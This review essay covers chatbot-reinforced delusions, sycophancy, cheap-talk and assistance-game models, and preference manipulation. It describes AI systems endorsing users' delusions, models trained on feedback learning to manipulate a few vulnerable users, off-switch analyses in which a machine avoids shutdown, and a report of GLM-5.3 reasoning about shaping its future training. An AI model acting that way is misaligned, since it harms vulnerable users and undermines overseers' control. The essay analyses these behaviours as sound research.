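Researchers can't ethically try to make people delusional, so the evidence on chatbots and delusions comes from simulations, chat logs and medical records. In *Technological folie à deux* (2025), Dohnány and colleagues proposed the central conjecture, that a user and a chatbot can strengthen each other's false beliefs, much as two people sometimes come to share a delusion. They ran 300 simulated conversations in which paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. Because a program played the user, the simulations show how a chatbot can respond to paranoia, but not how a person would respond to the chatbot.

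In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. After either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as it did after other messages, so a company that measured success by time spent chatting would have rated these conversations highly.

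*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used logs from 19 users to test whether the influence ran both ways. Its statistical model uses earlier delusional messages to predict whether a message will endorse a delusion. Each earlier message raises the odds, and its effect then fades. The table gives the strength of these effects on a logarithmic scale, where 1.1 means the odds roughly triple.

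| Influence | Initial strength | Turns until it halves | Average accumulated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on person | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Person on self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The person's messages had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on the person was weaker but lasted longer. The chatbot's earlier messages had the largest accumulated effect on its own later ones, which makes sense because a chatbot produces each reply from text that includes its earlier replies. Starting a new conversation should break the pattern, but one of the people Moore and colleagues studied repeatedly pasted a message into new conversations to restore the chatbot's old personality.

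A model without influence from chatbot to person fitted the logs much worse. This supports a feedback loop but doesn't prove it, because a worsening illness could make a person's messages more delusional and also draw more delusional replies. The labels may also exaggerate the influence. A language model labelled each message as delusional or not after reading the three before it, so one delusional message could have made it more likely to label the next one delusional.

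Medical records give a better idea of how often doctors see such cases. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), researchers searched the records of 215,712 patients at an American medical centre from December 2022 to April 2026. They found 28 people (0.013 per cent) whose chatbot use had apparently made psychosis worse. Seventeen of them were having their first psychotic episode. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had caused symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

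The true number may be higher, because the search could find only cases where staff had written about AI. Bergson and colleagues say their figure converges with one from OpenAI, which reported in October 2025 that 0.07 per cent of weekly users (700 per million) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. But the two figures measure different things, because OpenAI's includes people whose symptoms had nothing to do with a chatbot.

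An individual case can show what a chatbot said, but not what would have happened without it. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Drugs had caused his mania, so the chatbot was at most a contributing factor. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, concludes that the existing evidence suggests mechanisms but can't establish that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse.

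### Could ChatGPT be a parasite?

A chatbot could also harm a person without making her deluded. In *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025) imagine what they call a parasitic relationship. A person can find an answer herself, with effort, or ask a machine, which is easier but less reliable. The more she asks, the more the machine learns about her and the harder she finds it to manage alone.

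Hu-Bolz and Stovold model the interaction as a game with a user, a machine and an environment, each with two possible states. The user, for example, either knows a task well or doesn't. Adjustable weights determine how strongly each one affects the others. They then measure how unpredictable the states are (entropy), how much one state reveals about another (mutual information), and how much one side's past helps predict the other's future (transfer entropy).

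None of these metrics measures whether the user benefits. Suppose the user and the machine each have two states and spend half the time in each. Their mutual information is 1 bit if their states always match, but also if their states are always opposite. A machine that reliably helps the user can therefore get the same score as one that reliably hinders her. A sycophantic chatbot could also score well, since its replies closely follow the user's opinions.

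Transfer entropy does show direction. In the run that Hu-Bolz and Stovold call parasitic, the user strongly influenced the machine while the machine barely influenced the user. But they had set the weight of the machine's influence on the user at 0.1, compared with 6 in their closely coupled runs, so this result largely followed from their settings. The run also differs from their opening story, in which the machine has a great deal of influence and the user comes to depend on it. The user also doesn't lose information when the machine learns it from her.

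So the model isn't yet enough to answer the question in the paper's title. Hu-Bolz and Stovold plan to calibrate it with real users, which could show how closely a person and a chatbot are coupled and which of them has more influence. To tell whether the chatbot is a parasite, researchers would also need to test what people can do without it before and after months of use.

### Warmth without agreement

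Rapport with a chatbot can be good for people. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a therapy chatbot than those on a waiting list. The trial shows only that the chatbot was better than waiting, but that comparison is relevant because many people who need therapy are waiting for it.

A friendly manner may not be the problem either. Cheng and colleagues varied the chatbot's tone in one experiment and found that a warm, human-like style had no significant effect on whether people thought they were right or wanted to make amends. Whether the chatbot endorsed their behaviour did matter. A chatbot could therefore kindly tell the man who missed the wedding that he should call his brother.

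Warmth may be harder to separate from agreement in long conversations. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of models' safety with distressed and delusional users, found that longer runs of emotional validation were associated with worse safety scores (a correlation of about −0.33 for both kinds of user). Runs of hedged, indirect replies were associated with better scores, especially when the user was delusional. These are correlations, and they may arise because some models are both more validating and less safe.

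Newer models have improved in some respects. Bergson and colleagues cite simulations in which GPT-5.2 Instant challenged delusional ideas more often than GPT-4o, which did particularly badly in long conversations. But Moore and colleagues still found sycophancy and delusions in real conversations with GPT-5, and had too little data to say whether it was better than GPT-4o. Mehta and colleagues suggest testing whether a chatbot can recover after endorsing a delusion, for example by replaying real conversations up to that point. A model could respond well when a user first mentions a strange idea but still go along with it after 50 messages of agreement.

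## Agreement on meaning and agreement on goals

Two sides agree on meaning if both can show that they understand a topic or statement in the same way. They agree on goals if they want the same outcome, or accept the same way of choosing between outcomes. Teachback tests only agreement on meaning. A blog post, *was gordon pask right about conversation* (2013), observes that Pask's theory relies on "agreement" more than on any other concept, so it matters a good deal which kind he meant.

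Agreement on meaning and agreement on goals can each exist without the other. When people and GPT-5 named tangrams together, they shared a goal, but the listener still often chose the wrong figure. The opposite case, in which two sides understand each other perfectly but want different things, is harder for conversation theory to handle.

### A short session or a long one

A tutor and a student have to decide how long to meet. In a short session, he would spend 20 minutes showing her how to do her homework. In a long one, she would spend an hour solving new problems with hints. They meet only if both agree to the same length. The numbers show how much each of them values each outcome:

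| Outcome | Student | Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Short session | 3 | 1 |
| Long session | 1 | 3 |
| No session | 0 | 0 |

Suppose they go through a thorough teachback. She explains both plans to him, including why he thinks she would learn more in an hour. He explains why she wants to finish early tonight. Each could now argue the other's case, but no number in the table has changed.

Either session is stable once the tutor and student both expect it. A tutor who holds out for an hour when they expect a short session gets 0 instead of 1, as does a student who holds out for 20 minutes when they expect a long one. In Ashby's terms, neither side vetoes either arrangement, so stability can't determine which one they settle on, and neither can teachback.

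They may also fail to meet. If each insists on their own favourite three times in four, they choose the same length in only three cases out of eight, and each averages 0.75. Both would do better by reliably meeting for either session, since even the less favoured one is worth 1. Yet neither can gain by changing only their own odds, and none of the missed sessions involves a misunderstanding.

Tossing a coin would give each of them 2 on average, and so would taking turns, as the two males in the Colloquy of Mobiles could. If both accept the coin toss, they have agreed on goals in the second sense, although each still hopes for a different result.

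Other rules can give results that depend on the scale of the values. The two could agree to choose the session with the higher total, in which case the sessions tie at 4. But if the tutor's values were written on a scale ten times larger, as 10 and 30, the long session would win by 31 to 13, though nobody's wishes had changed.

Power can settle the matter without any rule. If the school's booking system offers only one-hour slots, the student has to choose between an hour, worth 1 to her, and nothing, worth 0, so she takes the hour. If she can instead get the answers from a chatbot, which she values at 2, she will turn down the hour and the tutor will have to accept 20 minutes. The outcome depends on what each can do without the other, and it can change without any change in how well they understand each other.

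Teachback is still worth trying first. The student may be refusing the hour because she expects a lecture. Once she learns that she would be solving problems, she may also value it at 3, in which case the conflict was only a misunderstanding. If she can explain the plan correctly and still refuses it, more explanation is unlikely to help.

### Why a biased adviser has to be vague

In the example so far, the tutor and student both know everything that matters. Often one side knows something the other doesn't, and then a conflict of goals also limits what they can tell each other. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a sender who has private information and a receiver who acts on the sender's report.

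Suppose the student needs *t* hours of practice, where *t* is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and the tutor knows *t*. He gives her advice, and she then chooses to practise for *a* hours. Her loss is (*a* − *t*)², so she wants to do exactly what she needs. His loss is (*a* − *t* − *b*)², where *b* is his bias. He charges by the hour, so he wants her to practise more than she needs, and if *b* is 0.1, he wants six minutes more.

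If she believed exact figures, he would add six minutes to each. She would learn to subtract six, he would start adding twelve, and the figures would soon mean nothing. A vaguer statement can stay informative. Suppose he says only "a little" when she needs less than some cut-off *c*, and "a lot" when she needs more. Her best response is the midpoint of that range, which is *c*/2 for "a little" and (1 + *c*)/2 for "a lot".

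He has no reason to lie if, exactly at the cut-off, he likes the two responses equally. His ideal there is *c* + *b*, which must therefore lie halfway between them:

*c* + *b* = ½ [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2]

This gives *c* = ½ − 2*b*. With a bias of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3, or 18 minutes. She practises for 9 minutes if he says "a little" and 39 if he says "a lot". At the cut-off, he would like her to practise for 24 minutes, which is 15 minutes from either response.

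He can't credibly use three messages because, by the same reasoning, each range must be longer than the one below it by 4*b*, or 0.4. Three ranges would have lengths of at least 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to more than the whole hour. With a bias of 0.01, he could use seven messages. With a bias of 0.25, the cut-off falls to 0, so he can tell her nothing she should act on, and she practises for half an hour whatever he says.

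These are upper limits, because even with no bias she might ignore him, and he might then have no reason to choose his words carefully. Shared goals make good communication possible but don't guarantee it.

The vagueness hurts the tutor too. With two messages, his average loss is about 0.041, but it would be only 0.01 if he always told the truth and she believed him. He would therefore benefit from committing to honesty in advance, but once he knows she needs 30 minutes, he gains by saying 36.

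Tutor and student agree completely on meaning here, because both know that "a lot" means more than 18 minutes, but their conflicting goals have reduced the vocabulary to two words. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the original proof that such arrangements exist, but confirms the theorem and gives a correct proof.

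A tutoring program would have a similar bias if its developer rewarded it for the time students spend in the app. It might tell a student that she needs another 37 minutes, but she could learn no more from this than from "a lot". The model also assumes that she knows about the bias. If she doesn't, she will believe the figure, and the program will mislead her rather than just fail to inform her.

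### Evidence that the student can check

The limits change if the tutor can prove what he says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts models like Crawford and Sobel's with an approach that Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, in which people can withhold information but can't lie.

Suppose a student needs 0, 20, 40 or 60 minutes of practice, with equal chances, and the tutor has a marked test that proves how many. If he kept quiet in every case, she would assume the average of 30. The same bias that made his words vague therefore gives him a reason to show the test when she needs 40 or 60 minutes. Silence would then mean 0 or 20 minutes, an average of 10, so he would also show the test when she needs 20. Silence can then only mean that she needs no practice.

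This depends on the student knowing that a test exists, being able to read it, and being suspicious if the tutor says nothing about it. If the tutor may not have tested her, his silence could be innocent. The truthful but sycophantic chatbot that Chandra and colleagues simulated took advantage of a similar lack of knowledge, because the user couldn't see which evidence it had left out.

A long or detailed explanation from an AI system is not necessarily verifiable. If a coding assistant explains in three paragraphs why its program works, the user still has to trust the explanation, unless the assistant also supplies tests that she can run and change. It also matters who chose the tests, since a program can pass ten easy ones and fail a harder one.

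Both sides can check the evidence and agree on the facts but still have different goals. Even after the student sees that she needs 40 minutes, the tutor's goal is still for her to do 46.

### Pask on conflict

Pask thought conversation could involve conflict, which he treated as a collision between thought processes, either between two people or inside one. In his doctoral thesis, *An Examination and Confirmation of a Macro Theory of Conversations*, Pangaro (1987) made the stronger claim that interaction must contain conflict if anything is to evolve, and must resolve it if concepts and individuals are to last.

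The thesis concerns Lp, Pask's formal rules for how topics interact. As people relate more topics to one another, ideas that had been separate have to interact, which can produce a new idea or reveal a conflict or an ambiguity. For example, the tutor and student may both say that 20 minutes is "enough", but he means enough to finish the worksheet and she means enough to pass the exam. When they try to plan the week together, the two meanings conflict, and they can resolve this by replacing "enough" with two separate terms.

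Pangaro wrote a program to simulate this process, in which "forces" pushed topics around depending on how they were connected. It produced conflict and resolution, and he took this as confirmation of Pask's theory. The simulation shows that the rules can generate such behaviour, but since no people took part, it can't show that people's minds follow those rules.

The remedy also does not settle the choice of session. Once the tutor and student have separated finishing the worksheet from passing the exam, they may find that they do want different things. The new terms would help them state the disagreement exactly, but one of them would still have to give way.

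In *The Limits of Togetherness* (1980), Pask distinguished communication, the passing of signals, from conversation, in which people share concepts, and argued that participants can be too close together as well as too far apart. If the student came to value everything exactly as the tutor does, they would never argue about an hour again, but they would also no longer have the two points of view that a conversation needs. This is a good reason not to treat agreement as success in itself, though it doesn't show what two people should do while they still differ.

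### From conversation to a deal

In *What is conversation?*, an article for interaction designers that draws on Pask, Dubberly and Pangaro give the clearest account of how conversation might lead to agreement on goals. They describe six steps. One participant opens a channel, and the other commits to engaging. The participants construct meaning, at least one of them changes, and they check whether their concepts match. Sometimes they then act together or make an exchange.

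They treat coordination and collaboration separately. In coordination, the goals are already fairly clear, and one side does something in return for payment or a favour. Collaboration starts earlier, with people agreeing on a goal. They then choose an action, and afterwards ask whether they completed it and whether it achieved the goal. If it didn't, they try a different action, and once they have run out of reasonable ones, they discuss changing the goal. One example is two people who want to eat together when one prefers Italian food and the other doesn't want to spend much.

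This goes well beyond teachback, because participants can discuss and revise goals. They can also bargain. In another example, one person offers to pick up the laundry if the other buys groceries. The other wants the car serviced too, and the first agrees to do both if the other also cooks dinner, a deal that satisfies them both.

The tutor and student could do the same. Suppose choosing the topic is worth an extra 1.5 to her and makes the session worth 0.5 less to him. A long session on her topic would then be worth 2.5 to each of them, which is better for both than tossing a coin. They could discover this bargain by talking about what else they care about, but not by repeatedly arguing about the session's length. But Dubberly and Pangaro don't say which bargain people should accept if several are possible, or what happens if people have nothing left to trade. In their diagram, people whose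 actions have failed go back to discussing their goals, and they could repeat this loop indefinitely.

The model is weaker on deception. Participants reach agreement when both judge that their concepts match, and a dishonest participant can pass that test, since a good liar has to understand what the other person believes. The exchange of favours also depends on each side being able to check that the other has done the job. If an assistant reports that it has tested a program and the user can't check, she may return the favour for work that nobody did.

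Power is the largest omission. Dubberly and Pangaro say that either side may break off at any time, and they list "peer-to-peer exchange" among the requirements for conversation. In his thesis, Pangaro similarly says that each participant treats the other as of equal rank and may decline to cooperate. These are reasonable conditions for a good conversation, but a student whose school requires the tutoring program can't leave it as easily as its supplier can withdraw it. Dubberly and Pangaro do consider the time, attention and stress that continuing a conversation involves for each participant, and a designer could extend this by asking what each would lose by stopping.

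Pask and his successors covered bargaining in outline and said little about deception. They mostly assumed that the parties had equal power, which excludes many relationships between people and the companies whose machines they use.

### Games in which the machine shares the goal

In his thesis, Pangaro hoped for software whose user could say that she knew the system knew her goal. This would make her more confident, but a machine could recognise her goal without pursuing it, just as a fraudster can know what his victim wants without trying to provide it. The machine also has to be built to pursue her goal.

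Assistance games assume that the human and the machine share a goal. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced them in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The robot starts with a range of possibilities and narrows them down by observing what she does. She therefore has a reason to teach it, perhaps by doing a task in a more revealing way than she would alone.

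This corresponds to a bias of zero in Crawford and Sobel's model. A student who asks such a robot for 20 minutes has no reason to exaggerate, because the robot gains nothing by giving her more or less than she wants. Li and Song's two networks also had no conflict of interest, because they shared one reward.

The assumption also changes the session example. An assistance-game tutor would have only the student's values, so it would settle on the short session as soon as it learned them. The human tutor's value of 3 for the long session would no longer count. That may be right if he only wanted a larger fee, but if he was thinking of her exam, the decision would also ignore something she might later care about.

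The off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, applies the same idea to control. A robot doesn't know whether the human would want it to take a certain action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let her decide. As an invented example, suppose the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to her and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and she knows which case it is, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

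A robot that maximises her reward will therefore let her control the switch. It does so because she has information the robot lacks, so it has less reason to wait for her if she makes mistakes or if it becomes more certain. If she chooses wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is better than acting only if *e* is below 0.4. If the robot is 95 per cent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so it should wait only if she is wrong less than one time in twenty.

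The argument fails without the shared reward. Suppose training has in effect given the robot +10 whenever the action goes ahead, whatever it does for the human. Acting is worth 10 to the robot and waiting is worth 6, because the human would stop the action 40 per cent of the time. Knowing exactly what she wants would not make the robot wait. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey made a related objection by constructing cases in which errors in the robot's model of the human's reward remove its incentive to obey a shutdown instruction.

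A shared goal is not enough, even when the model is right. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a game in which the machine may know things that the human doesn't. Even when the human is perfectly rational and both have identical rewards, the best strategy sometimes has the machine avoid being switched off, because the human might stop a good action for lack of information. Letting them exchange a limited number of messages never lowers their joint reward, but it can make the machine defer less often. The two sides agree on goals by definition, but they can't share everything they know.

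Assistance games improve on a machine with a fixed objective, because a machine that is uncertain what the user wants has a reason to ask. They are a poor model of a conflict between a user and a company, because the mathematics starts with a machine that somebody has already given the same reward as the user.

### When the machine can change what people want

The basic assistance game also assumes that the human's goal stays fixed while the robot learns it. In 1952, the trainer of Ashby's homeostat likewise had a fixed goal. Micah Carroll and colleagues dropped this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), which models people whose preferences change, partly because of what an AI system does.

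Suppose a program plans one session a week for a student over ten weeks. She values a short session at 3 and a long one at 1, but after two weeks of long sessions she would value each long one at 4. By the values she holds at the time of each session, ten long sessions are worth 1 + 1 + 8 × 4 = 34 and ten short ones are worth 30. By the values she started with, the ten long sessions are worth 10. The program should therefore change her preferences if it uses the first standard and leave them alone if it uses the second.

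Neither standard is right in general. The numbers would be the same whether she has come to enjoy mathematics or has come to depend on the program and can't face a problem without it. Judging by her old values would rule out the first outcome, which is one of the best things a teacher can achieve, while judging by her new ones would reward the program for the harm in the second.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining the right objective when preferences can change. Each either allowed influence that people might not want or made the system too cautious about influencing them at all. They concluded that there may be no straightforward solution. They also show that leaving influence out of the objective isn't enough, because a system can still earn more approval by changing what people want, as a flattering chatbot does.

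Williams, Carroll and colleagues found this happening in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded manipulative replies. Even when only 2 per cent of users did so, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with the others. A good average score can therefore hide serious harm to a few people. Real users are more varied than simulated ones, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in products.

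One reply is to stop treating preferences as the target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an AI system follow standards that suit its social role and that the people concerned negotiate and agree on. A tutor, for instance, might have a duty to leave students able to work alone, however much they enjoyed being helped. That duty would justify the long session better than the tutor's wish for a larger fee does, and it would also be a reason not to make a student dependent. But students, parents, teachers and developers would have to negotiate the standards, and, like the tutor and student, they could find several stable agreements and have unequal power to choose between them.

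Influence can also run the other way if a machine in training takes account of how its trainer will change it. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, found that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions might shape later models through training. It seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers intended, but a learner that models its trainer this way could also protect goals the trainer is trying to remove.
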